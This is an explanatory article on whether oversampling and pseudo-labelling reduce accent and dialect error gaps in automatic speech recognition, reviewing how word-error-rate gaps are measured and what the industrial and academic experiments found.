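# Oversampling and pseudo-labelling as remedies for accent gaps in speech recognition

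## How speech recognition errors are compared across accents

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into text for dictation software, video captions and voice assistants. It tends to get more words wrong for speakers of African American English, many regional dialects and English as a second language than for speakers of the standard variety. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, reports that automated job interviews transcribe second-language applicants less accurately and that medical dictation makes more errors on accented speech, where the wrong word may be a drug name or a dose.

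Oversampling and pseudo-labelling are two proposed remedies that change a recogniser's training data but not its design. Oversampling gives the speakers it transcribes less accurately a larger share of that data. Pseudo-labelling adds untranscribed recordings of those speakers, with transcripts generated by a machine. Whether either remedy works depends partly on how the gap between two groups of speakers is measured, because one common measure can show the gap shrinking while another shows it growing.

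A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, which are usually typed by a person. During training, the network guesses the text, and a program scores the guess against the transcript and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right text more probable next time. Over many thousands of hours, these adjustments produce a usable system. Each recording has a small effect, so a variety of English that supplies one recording in a thousand has little influence on the result. Lin and colleagues note that training corpora favour the prestigious varieties.

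### Accent, dialect and ethnicity

In linguistics, accent means pronunciation, while dialect also includes grammar and vocabulary. Markl and Lai, in *Everyone has an accent*, note that by these definitions all speech is accented and the standard variety is a dialect like any other. They read 94 papers on "accented" speech from Interspeech, a large speech technology conference, and found that some contrasted accented speakers with speakers who have "no accent". Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, report the same misconception in research on speech recognition. A reader who does not know the local norms cannot tell which variety an "unaccented" test set contains.

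"Variety" is the neutral word when the distinction between accent and dialect does not matter. In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) count Texan English as both an accent and a dialect, and give African American Vernacular English as an example of a social rather than regional dialect. African American English (AAE) is the broader and now more usual name for this variety, which many Black Americans use and which has its own sound system, grammar and vocabulary.

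*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) describes two features of African American English (AAE) that come up repeatedly in work on recognition errors. Consonant cluster reduction simplifies a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'". This pronunciation feature also occurs in other varieties of English. The null copula is a grammatical feature that leaves out "is" or "are" in the present tense, as in "she happy". Both features follow rules. For example, AAE speakers drop the copula only where standard English would allow a contraction such as "she's".

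Ethnicity groups people by identity rather than by how they speak, and a Black American may use many features of African American English, a few, or none. Researchers often compare ethnic groups anyway because people can report their ethnicity on a form, while most cannot report features of their speech, such as how often they reduce consonant clusters.

### Word error rate and the gap between groups

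The standard measure of accuracy is word error rate (WER). A program lines up the machine's transcript with a human one and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). It then divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "she sent the cold soup back" and the recogniser produces "she had sent the coal soup". It has inserted "had", substituted "coal" for "cold" and deleted "back". Three errors against six spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 50%. Insertions can push the WER above 100%, for example when a recogniser keeps repeating a phrase.

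Three common measures compare the word error rates (WERs) of two groups. If one group has a WER of 30% and the other 20%, the absolute gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap divides that difference by the better-served group's WER, which gives 50%. The ratio of the worst group's WER to the best group's is 1.5. For a fixed pair of groups, the ratio equals the relative gap plus one, so those two measures always rise and fall together, but the absolute gap can move in the opposite direction.

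In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) measured each ethnic group's WER as they removed layers from a recogniser's network to shrink it. After they removed eight layers, WER rose from 27.2% to 51.0% for Black speakers and from 13.7% to 26.5% for Asian speakers. The absolute gap between the two groups grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, but the ratio fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92. By the ratio, the smaller model was fairer, even though it got about half of Black speakers' words wrong. The overall average can also mislead. Removing just the first two layers lowered WER across all speakers from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised it by 0.9 points for Black speakers.

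Those figures come from Fair-Speech, a test set that Meta released and that much recent work uses. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. The team paid 593 people in the United States, including 180 Black and 124 white speakers, to make about 26,500 recordings of voice commands. Speakers stated their own age, gender, ethnicity, income band and first language, but the set has no dialect labels. They put the commands in their own words, in response to prompts such as how they would search for a song, so differences in wording could affect comparisons between groups. Some later papers wrongly describe the recordings as read sentences. The Black group also has many more recordings of men than of women, and men had higher error rates than women on every model that Veliche and colleagues tried, so the gaps by ethnicity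 and gender are partly confounded.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, ran nine openly available models on Fair-Speech. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest WER for Black speakers of the nine, at 8.45%. Its WER for white speakers was only 2.79%, which makes the relative gap 203%. Whisper-large-v3, a model from OpenAI, had WERs of 10.25% and 9.42%, a relative gap of 9%. Anyone ranking the two by relative gap would choose Whisper, and a Black user would get more errors as a result. (Ginjala and colleagues call 203% the largest relative gap they found, but their own figures for a smaller Qwen model, 11.01% against 3.00%, work out at 267%.)

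The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the choice of formula. Whisper had its lowest error rate, 3.27%, for Asian speakers. With that group as the baseline, Whisper's ratio of worst to best error rate is 3.13, compared with 3.03 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, and the apparent difference between the two models nearly disappears.

Papers also calculate the relative gap between groups in different ways. Veliche and colleagues divide the difference in WER by the worse-served group's WER instead of the better-served group's. For one of their models, with a WER of 14.21% for Black speakers and 6.29% for white speakers, they report a relative gap of 56%. Dividing by the lower figure gives 126%. All these measures also improve if the better-served group's results get worse, which fairness researchers call levelling down. Readers therefore need both groups' error rates before and after to interpret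 a claim that a method "cut the gap by 40%".

### The 2020 audit

Researchers had reported dialect effects on recognition before 2020, but Koenecke, Nam and colleagues drew wide attention to the gap with *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). They tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They used 2,141 short stretches of speech from each group, matched on the speaker's age and gender and on the length of the recording. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system had a higher WER for Black speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate (27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers) and Apple's the least (45% and 23%).

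The average error rates understate how often transcripts were unusable. If a transcript is unusable when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the recordings of Black speakers produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. Recognisers of that period used one component to process sound and another, the language model, to estimate which word was likely to come next. Vocabulary did not explain the gap, since 98 to 99% of the words that either group used appeared somewhere in the systems' output. Word order did not seem to explain it either. They could not inspect the companies' language models, but the Black speakers' sentences were, on average, easier for three public models to predict. The most direct test used 206 pairs of identical short phrases, each pair spoken by a Black and a white speaker of the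 same gender and similar age. The gap persisted, with a WER of 28% for Black speakers and 12% for white speakers on Apple's system, and 13% and 7% on Microsoft's. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in pronunciation and rhythm, and that the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in training. The conclusion about training is an inference, because they had examined the systems' output but not their training data.

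The phrase test shows that pronunciation alone can produce a gap, but it cannot show whether grammar also contributes, because it holds grammar constant. Mojarad and Tang tested this with 10,036 utterances from 223 AAE speakers and five recognisers. The null copula raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while consonant cluster reduction mostly affected the word that contained it. Where both features occurred, their effects were additive. The 2020 explanation therefore seems correct but incomplete, which matters when choosing what speech to add to the training data.

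The audit also illustrates why ethnicity is a loose stand-in for dialect. Its Black speakers came from three places, and Koenecke and colleagues counted AAE features per word in a sample from each. Princeville, in rural North Carolina, had the most (0.19 per word) and a median WER of 38%. Washington, DC, had 0.088 per word and a median WER of 31%. Rochester, New York, had only 0.047 per word and a median WER of 20%, close to the 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites where the white speakers lived. Rochester contributed just 13 speakers, so its figure is weak evidence about the city as a whole, but it does suggest that the systems made more errors because of a way of speaking, not because the speakers were Black.

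All the white speakers in the study were Californian and all the Black speakers came from the eastern United States, so some of the gap might have been regional. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, compared speakers from a single region, the Pacific Northwest, and found a mean WER of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers across four commercial systems. This is only weak evidence that the gap is not just regional, because there were four speakers in each group, they were reading word lists, the tests date from 2022, and one of the four systems (IBM's) showed no gap between these two groups.

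*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of varied English accents. In each dataset, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across datasets and shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight, even though systems have improved a great deal since 2020. Picking the worst accent makes the gaps look large, and most of the accents belonged to second-language speakers, so the result does not transfer directly to African American English. It is still good evidence that larger models and datasets do not reliably remove accent gaps.

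### The two remedies and the dispute over them

Oversampling increases a group's share of the training examples by repeating its existing examples or adding new ones. If AAE makes up 1% of the recordings and training uses those recordings five times as often as the rest, its share rises to nearly 5%.

A pseudo-label is a machine-generated transcript used in training as if a person had written it. Pseudo-labels are attractive because recordings are plentiful but human transcription is slow and expensive.

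The model that produces the pseudo-labels is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. One of the systems Veliche and colleagues tested was a student trained on over 2 million hours of social media video. People transcribed 29,800 of those hours, and larger teacher models transcribed the rest. Training on a mixture of human and machine transcripts like this is called semi-supervised training.

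Developers can apply either remedy from the start or in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Google's *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) combined a dialect classifier with coarse location data to select speech that was likely to be African American English (AAE), then fine-tuned a recogniser on it. The word error rate (WER) for AAE fell by 7.7% in relative terms, and the gap with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. The gap fell by a larger percentage because it is only part of the error rate. If one group's WER is 10% and the other's is 8%, taking 0.8 percentage points off the first cuts its errors by 8% and the gap by 40%.

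Most of the large industrial experiments with oversampling and pseudo-labelling date from 2022 and 2023, and people still disagree about what they established. The case for both remedies starts from the diagnosis by Koenecke and colleagues that recognisers fail on speech that was scarce in their training data, so more of it should help. Supporters of pseudo-labelling add that the shortage is of transcripts, not recordings. Critics reply that the teacher model makes most of its mistakes on the speakers the remedy is meant to help, and that the student model will learn those mistakes.

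Others doubt that changing the mix of data is the right remedy. Veliche and colleagues suspect that data alone may not produce a fair model and call for new modelling techniques. Mojarad and Tang would still change the data, but by choosing utterances with the features that cause errors instead of adding dialect speech indiscriminately. Another view is that extra speech from almost anyone would help as much as speech from the underserved group. Giving one group a larger share of the data also leaves a smaller share for everyone else, which may make recognition worse for them. Choosing speakers for training and testing by ethnicity or location may also direct the remedy to people like the Rochester speakers, who had little need of it.

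## The case for giving underserved speakers a larger share of the training data

Training lowers a recogniser's average error over all the training recordings. A group that supplies under 1% of the recordings barely affects that average, even if the recogniser handles its speech badly. Supporters of oversampling think this explains much of the accent gap. They argue that a network could learn the underserved variety well, but that errors on it count for too little in ordinary training, and that a larger share of the data would give them more weight. Oversampling is also convenient because the finished recogniser can be used without identifying a speaker's group.

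### How group size enters the average

The score that training tries to lower is called the loss. A recording's loss is high when the network gave the correct transcript a low probability. If the speakers fall into K groups, the average loss over the whole training set is

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_K L_K

where each p is a group's share of the recordings and each L on the right is that group's own average loss. Take a bottom cohort (a set of speakers with worse than average recognition) with 0.8% of the data, and a top cohort made up of everyone else:

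L = 0.008 × L_bottom + 0.992 × L_top

Suppose the bottom cohort supplies 0.8% of the training data and the top cohort supplies the other 99.2%. If a change to the network would lower the top cohort's loss by 0.01, training favours it unless it raises the bottom cohort's loss by more than 1.24, since 0.008 × 1.24 equals 0.992 × 0.01. If the bottom cohort had 9% of the data, that limit would fall to about 0.10, because its weight relative to the top cohort's would rise roughly twelvefold, from 0.8/99.2 to 9/91.

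This argument assumes that the network can recognise one group's speech better only by recognising the other's worse. A large enough network may fit both groups' recordings almost perfectly, and each group's share of the training data then has little effect. The argument is therefore strongest for a small network trained on more speech than it can fit without errors.

### Choosing the new share

Developers who train one model on many languages face the same problem, and they usually set the shares with a formula called temperature sampling. If group g has n_g recordings, its new share is

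n_g^(1/T) / (n₁^(1/T) + … + n_K^(1/T))

The temperature, T, controls how far the shares move towards equality. T = 1 leaves them unchanged, and a very high T makes them nearly equal. With T = 2, the formula takes the square root of each share. The square roots of 0.008 and 0.992 are about 0.089 and 0.996, so the bottom cohort's share rises from 0.8% to 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.996), or about 8%. With T = 5, it would be about 28%.

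*Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, compared several settings of this rule on a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Keeping each language's share of the data as collected gave by far the worst results for languages with little data. Giving every language an equal share, the most extreme setting, gave the best results when the team grouped languages by how much data they had. Accents of one language have far more in common than separate languages do, so an underserved accent already benefits from recordings of other accents and may have less to gain from a larger share.

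A developer could instead leave the data unchanged and multiply the loss on each bottom-cohort recording by twelve. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two approaches are equivalent if the network processes the entire dataset before every adjustment. In practice, it processes a small random batch each time, so a multiplied loss causes a very large adjustment whenever a rare example appears, while oversampling includes those examples more often and keeps the adjustments ordinary in size. In their translation model, the variance of the adjustments was 2.25 with the multiplied loss and 0.62 with oversampling. The model therefore learned faster with oversampling, though both methods eventually reached the same loss.

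The drawback of faster learning was overfitting. Li and colleagues also trained a model to translate English into French, with 40 million training examples, and into Romanian, with 600,000. At temperatures of 3 and 5, it began to overfit the Romanian before it had finished learning the French. It kept improving on the Romanian training examples while getting worse on new ones. At T = 5, each Romanian example comes up about 29 times as often as a French one. *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in a text model trained on English and several smaller languages.

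Li and colleagues' solution was to start at T = 5 and drop to T = 1 halfway through training. On a separate translation task with eight languages, they measured the effect using BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Compared with leaving the shares alone, this approach raised the score by 3.1 points for the languages with the least data and lowered it by 0.2 points for those with the most.

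### Repeating recordings and adding new ones

The weighted objective depends only on each group's share of the training data, so repeated recordings count the same as new ones, even though the two can affect a large network very differently.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted errors on one animal up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the networks classified photographs as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared, and networks trained with very different error weights classified most individual photographs the same way. Removing photographs of one animal had a lasting effect that heavier weights on the remaining ones did not undo.

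This is probably because these networks end up classifying every training example correctly. Further training then mainly moves the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so its position depends on where the examples lie, not on how many copies of each there are. Mathematicians had proved this for simple linear networks, and *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and reached the same conclusion.

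None of this work used speech, and the effect of weighting fades slowly. Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 passes to see it fade fully in a language model that people normally fine-tune for three or four. A recogniser trained for a few passes over hundreds of thousands of hours of audio would probably keep most of the benefit of repetition. The benefit is more likely to fade when a developer fine-tunes a large model for dozens of passes on a small set. Byrd and Lipton also found that a common penalty on large parameter values (L2 regularisation) preserved some of the effect of weighting.

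*Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Wang, Thakkar and Mathews, 2023) provides direct evidence from speech on a related problem, memorisation. The researchers made synthetic recordings of seven random words played at four times normal speed. A recogniser that had not been trained on such recordings got almost every character wrong, so an accurate transcript could only come from memorisation. They added each recording to the fine-tuning data between 1 and 16 times, then ranked the model's accuracy on it against its accuracy on 20,000 similar recordings that were not in the training data. The more often a recording appeared, the higher it ranked. After 16 appearances, a model with 600 million parameters almost always transcribed the recording better than all 20,000 others. A follow-up, *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024),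 detected some memorisation after a single appearance.

Raising a group from 0.8% to 9% of the training data by repetition alone means using each of its recordings about twelve times as often as anyone else's, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues tested. A network could then lower the group's training loss by memorising particular sentences, without learning much about the accent. Wang and colleagues used speech at four times normal speed, which is much harder to generalise from than ordinary accented speech. Their experiment therefore shows that large recognisers can memorise repeated recordings, but leaves open how much they would do so here. They also found that capping the size of the adjustment that each small group of recordings could cause, which took little extra computation, greatly reduced memorisation and slightly lowered the larger model's word error rate (WER),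 from 4.00% to 3.87%.

New recordings avoid most of these problems because they add new voices, sentences and rooms, but someone has to collect and transcribe them. Amazon saved the cost of human transcription by using a machine.

### Amazon's 2022 experiment

The best-known industrial test of oversampling comes from the team behind Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) defined their bottom cohort as speakers in 431 of about 41,700 US ZIP codes, each with at least 75% of residents sharing one census characteristic. They chose the characteristic, which they do not name, because it gave the largest gap in the recogniser's confidence in its own transcripts. Speakers in these ZIP codes made similar requests to everyone else, so differences in use did not explain the gap. These speakers supplied less than 1% of the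 training data, which Dheram and colleagues suspected was one of the root causes.

The recogniser was small, with 39 million parameters, and was trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of requests to the assistant. A group's share of the training data should matter most under these conditions. Dheram and colleagues selected more recordings from the bottom cohort's ZIP codes, had a stronger teacher model transcribe them, and trained a new version of the recogniser with the extra speech. This raised the cohort's share of the training examples from 0.8% to 9.0%.

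The relative gap in WER between the cohorts fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The bottom cohort's WER fell by 5.0% in relative terms, and the top cohort's rose by 1.6%. Amazon did not publish the error rates, but if the top cohort's original rate is set at 100, the bottom cohort's rate fell from 156.3 to 148.5 and the top cohort's rose to 101.6.

This is a real but modest improvement for the bottom cohort. A twelvefold increase in relative weight removed 18% of the relative gap (10.1 of 56.3 points). If scarcity were the whole cause, we would expect a larger effect, although errors in the machine transcripts and the many people in those ZIP codes who speak like the top cohort may have limited it. The result is also uncertain, because the bottom cohort's test set contained two hours of speech, against 31 for the top cohort, and Dheram and colleagues give no margins of error.

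A more serious limitation is that the experiment both raised the bottom cohort's share and added new audio with pseudo-labels. The 5.0% improvement could have come from the extra weight, the new voices and sentences, or what the student model learned from a stronger teacher. Two further training runs would have helped to separate these effects. One would repeat the bottom cohort's original recordings until their share reached 9%, with no new audio. The other would add the same number of machine-transcribed recordings from the top cohort. Dheram and colleagues report neither run, so their result supports the combined method but cannot show that the larger share caused the improvement.

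### Experiments that varied the balance of transcribed speech

Academic researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of a group's share of the training data, because they can hold the amount of data fixed and have people check all the transcripts. Many of them studied gender, which datasets label more often than accent. An early study, *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (2019), found that a system trained mostly on men's speech had a word error rate 24% higher for women than for men. It linked this gap to the imbalance in the training data but did not test the link by retraining the system on a different mixture.

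In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) built 11 training sets from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Each set had 2,671 files, and women's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They fine-tuned Whisper-small, a 240-million-parameter version of Whisper, on each set and tested it on 33 other readers. The results followed no steady pattern. Women's word error rate was 8.48% after training on no women, 9.59% at 80% women and 7.62% at 100%. The smallest gap between men's and women's error rates, 0.06 percentage points, came from the set without any women.

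ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that the best mixture is around 60 to 70% women, but their figures are too erratic to support that. The WER for all speakers went from 9.12% at 60% women to 7.58% at 70% and 9.91% at 80%. Random variation between training runs is a likelier explanation for these swings than such small changes in the mixture. The average WER for women was almost the same in the five sets with the fewest women (8.59%) as in the five with the most (8.62%), while for men it rose from 8.97% to 9.43%. Whisper had also already been trained on a vast amount of speech from both sexes, so this experiment provides little evidence about a group that is scarce in the original training data.

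*Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All*, a second paper from the same team (ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025), is weak evidence for balancing, even though its balanced model made far fewer errors. The team fine-tuned Whisper-small on the Fair-Speech voice commands, once as collected and once with equal amounts of speech from men and women. On recordings of clinical interviews, the ordinary version had a WER of about 43% and the balanced version about 17%. The original training set was already 46% male, so balancing hardly changed it. The balanced version was also trained with update steps 100 times smaller, which probably explains why it lost less of its earlier ability.

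Maison and Estève (2023), in *Some voices are too common*, tested accents as well as gender and age. They built French training sets of exactly 50,000 recordings each, or about 71 hours, from Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. They used each set to fine-tune a 317-million-parameter model already trained on 7,739 hours of untranscribed French, almost none of it in accents from outside France. Three of the sets had the same number of speakers and differed in the proportion with an accent from outside France.

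| Training set | Speakers | WER, accent of France | WER, other accents | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent of France only | 432 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 52% |
| Half and half | 432 | 13.4% | 18.0% | 34% |
| Other accents only | 432 | 14.0% | 17.6% | 26% |
| Random sample | about 5,275 | 12.6% | 17.4% | 38% |
| Equal shares by accent, age and gender | 1,079 | 12.8% | 16.9% | 32% |

Maison and Estève found that even the set made up entirely of other accents gave those speakers a slightly higher WER than the random sample did. The set with equal shares improved on the random sample, but not by a statistically significant amount. They concluded that the number of speakers matters more than demographic balance, and attributed the remaining gap to the model's earlier training.

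However, the random sample had twelve times as many speakers as the accent sets, so this comparison mixes the effect of accent balance with the effect of speaker variety. The results are much more favourable to oversampling among the three sets with 432 speakers. Raising the share of other accents from none to half cut the WER for those accents by 1.5 points and raised it by 0.6 points for the accent of France. Going from half to all cut the WER for other accents by a further 0.4 points and raised it for the accent of France by another 0.6. That last step is the least reliable, because Maison and Estève ran short of recordings in other accents and had to repeat some. The weighted objective predicts this pattern, with diminishing returns as the share grows.

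The clearest test of a dialect's share comes from Irish, which has three main dialects and no spoken standard. Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, fine-tuned the same 300-million-parameter model on different mixtures of Ulster, Connacht and Munster speech. One mixture had 11 hours of each dialect. Another had no Ulster speech and 16 hours of each of the others, and both included about five hours from non-native speakers, so the totals were nearly equal. Ulster speakers had a WER of 52.7% without Ulster speech in training and 39.7% with it. Munster speakers lost 1.1 points when Ulster speech took some of their dialect's place, and Connacht speakers gained 1.8. (All the error rates are high because Lonergan and colleagues left out the language model, which might have favoured one dialect.)

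A group's need for its own data also depended on how close its dialect was to the others. Removing Munster speech raised the WER for Munster speakers from 34.1% to 46.2%. Removing Connacht speech raised the WER for Connacht speakers only from 34.2% to 39.1%, and removing Munster speech raised it almost as much. Connacht lies between the other two regions, and its speakers seem to benefit from their neighbours' recordings, which a count of hours alone would not show.

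Even in the largest balanced training set, with about 46 hours of each dialect, WER was 26.3% for Ulster speakers and 20.0% for Munster speakers, a relative gap of 32%. Lonergan and colleagues therefore suggest giving Ulster more than a third of the data. Another of their experiments, which added 30 hours of speech from a single dialect to a smaller balanced set, shows roughly what that might achieve. Adding Ulster speech reduced Ulster WER from 37.4% to 31.0%, but Munster WER fell too, and the gap only narrowed from 22% to 20%. Adding Munster speech instead reduced Ulster WER to 34.5%, 3.5 points higher than with Ulster speech, and widened the gap to 46%.

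Later work on accents also finds that training on matching speech usually helps, with exceptions. *PAREDA* (2026) presents a dataset of research discussions in Indian, Australian and Chinese accents, and tests models of four sizes after fine-tuning them on one accent at a time. Models tuned on Indian or Australian speech could do much worse on Chinese speakers. But the largest model had its biggest increase in errors on Australian speakers after tuning on Australian speech, which suggests that vocabulary and speaking style also affected the results.

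Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, tested whether training on a mixture of accents helps a recogniser with accents absent from its training data. They used an hour of speech from each of 20 English speakers, starting with Americans only and then replacing up to four with Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand speakers. This helped second-language speakers with six other accents only a little. Nobody in training shared an accent with the test speakers, so the result does not count against oversampling. In a separate experiment, Yong and colleagues trained on a single American speaker, using up to 40 hours of speech. As the hours increased, errors on other American speakers kept falling, but the recogniser still got about 20% of characters wrong for second-language speakers.

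## The case for training on untranscribed speech from underserved groups

Supporters of pseudo-labelling see transcription as the main obstacle to adding new recordings from underserved groups, because people in these groups already use voice search and post videos. If a machine can write transcripts that are good enough to train on, the shortage of usable data largely disappears.

Even Google has far more untranscribed speech than transcribed speech. For *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label* (2022), Hwang, Sim and colleagues had 27,000 hours of voice searches with human transcripts and 900,000 hours without. In *Large-scale ASR Domain Adaptation using Self- and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021), Hwang, Misra and colleagues, also at Google, adapted a recogniser to a new kind of speech using 3% of the data available for it. Their recogniser performed as well as one that had all the data.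 Smaller projects have even fewer transcripts. *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) describes a recogniser for young children that started from five minutes of transcribed child speech.

### The procedure

*A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR* (2026) describes pseudo-labelling as the dominant approach to semi-supervised learning. For an underserved group, the usual steps are:

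1. Train a teacher on whatever transcribed speech is available, even if most of it comes from other speakers.
2. Select untranscribed recordings of the group, for example by location, by the accent that speakers report, or with a program that classifies dialects by their sound.
3. Run the teacher on these recordings to produce a transcript of each.
4. Discard the transcripts that look doubtful.
5. Train the student on the remaining recordings, usually mixed with human-transcribed speech.
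6. If wanted, make the student the new teacher and go back to step 3.

Step 4 requires a way to spot bad transcripts without having correct ones for comparison. A common method uses the teacher's own confidence. A recogniser gives each word it outputs a probability, P, and the score for a transcript of n words is the average of the logarithms:

score = (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_n) / n

A transcript whose four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same score as one in which every word has a probability of 0.52, so one doubtful word can be enough to exclude a short recording. Other checks compare the output of several models or look for implausible speaking rates. Tadevosyan, Karpov and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Semi-Supervised Pipeline for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried dropping recordings whose transcripts had fewer than 5 or more than 21 characters per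 second.

Discarding machine transcripts may not always help. In *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation*, Lei, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three recognisers on Indian-accented English. Using all 30,000 machine transcripts doubled the weakest recogniser's word error rate (WER), from 14.9% to 30.1%, while using only the 1,751 that passed strict checks lowered it to 12.7%. The strongest recogniser did slightly better with all the transcripts (6.9%) than with a selected 15% of the hours (7.1%), so the checks saved training time but did not reduce its errors.

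Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StreamHear*, also got their best results by keeping all the machine transcripts. On recordings of company earnings calls from around the world, their student model's WER was 11.8% with all the transcripts and 12.0% with only the highest-confidence quarter. Tadevosyan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from filtering in Spanish or Portuguese. Filtering seems to be worthwhile mainly when the recogniser is weak, which is more likely for underserved speakers.

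Repeating pseudo-labelling as the model improves can lower the error rate much more than doing it once. In a standard test, Tadevosyan and colleagues had 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks and 860 hours of untranscribed ones. Training only on the transcribed part gave a WER of 35.8% on the harder test recordings. Adding one fixed set of machine transcripts lowered it to 24.2%. Continually replacing the transcripts with new ones from the improving model lowered it to 12.2% after the same number of passes through the data, and to 10.1% with further training.

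The gains eventually stop. The WER of Hwang and colleagues' teacher on voice searches fell from 4.3% to 4.1% after one round and 4.0% after two, but a third round brought no further improvement. They warn that several rounds without any human transcripts can reinforce the teacher's mistakes, and recommend mixing in a small amount of human-transcribed speech. Adding more untranscribed audio can also make results worse. With 80 hours of transcribed Portuguese, Tadevosyan and colleagues got lower error rates on all four of their test sets by adding 2,000 hours of untranscribed speech than by adding 2,500.

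### Why a student can learn from imperfect transcripts

A student model can improve by training on a teacher model's guesses, partly because the teacher can often work out an unfamiliar pronunciation from the words around it. If a speaker pronounces "cold soup" as "col' soup", the teacher may still write "cold" because "soup" follows. The student then trains on a recording of "col'" paired with the right word, and after enough such recordings it can recognise the pronunciation with less help from context. Scattered mistakes in the teacher's transcripts do limited damage because they push the student's parameters in different directions. Consistent mistakes are more harmful because the student can learn them.

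Developers also make the student's task harder. The teacher transcribes the original recording, and the student has to produce the same transcript from a version with added noise or with parts of the sound masked. *Fotheidil* (2025), which describes a transcription system for Irish, explains that this forces the student to rely on features of speech that survive in varied conditions.

The teacher can also be more accurate than the student could ever be. A voice assistant or live captioning system must respond within a fraction of a second, which limits its size, and it must output each word before receiving much of what follows. In the soup example, it might write "coal" before "soup" arrives. The teacher works on finished recordings, so it can be several times larger and can use later audio to interpret earlier sounds. *Improving Streaming Automatic Speech Recognition With Non-Streaming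 Model Distillation On Unsupervised Data* (2020) describes an early large-scale use of this approach, in which Google trained live recognisers on up to 3 million hours of YouTube audio and lowered error rates in four languages.

Hwang and colleagues measured the benefit of a strong teacher by training a 155-million-parameter student on human transcripts and, separately, on transcripts from a 600-million-parameter teacher. The student's WER on voice searches was 5.9% with the human transcripts and 5.1% with the machine ones. The researchers believe the machine transcripts were better partly because they were more consistent. An extra stage of training aimed directly at reducing word errors lowered the WER with human transcripts to 5.5%, closing about half of the gap without a teacher.

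This is strong evidence that machine transcripts can replace human ones for speech that the teacher handles well, but much weaker evidence about underserved groups. The teacher had trained on 575,000 hours of speech, including 80,000 hours of human-transcribed English dialects, and Hwang and colleagues do not report results by accent. They also say that training a good first teacher remains an open problem for languages with little transcribed speech.

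Liu and colleagues' experiment is closer to the accent problem, because the companies on their earnings calls came from seven English-speaking regions. Their student model outputs words with a built-in delay of 0.16 seconds, while the teacher can use each whole segment. Fine-tuning the student on 25 hours of human-transcribed calls lowered its WER from 13.6% to 12.5%. Adding 63 hours of machine-transcribed speech lowered it to 11.8%, close to the teacher's 11.2%. These are averages over all the regions, so the gap between accents could have narrowed or widened.

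### Early experiments with accents

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *AIPNet*, tested pseudo-labelling on nine accents of English. They had about 3,800 hours of short requests from paid volunteers, and in one set of experiments they used human transcripts only for the American speakers. An ordinary recogniser trained on those transcripts had a WER of 10.6% for American speakers and 31.8% for the other eight accents. They then used a model trained on American speech to transcribe those eight accents, and trained the recogniser on all nine, which lowered its WER for the eight to 27.8%.

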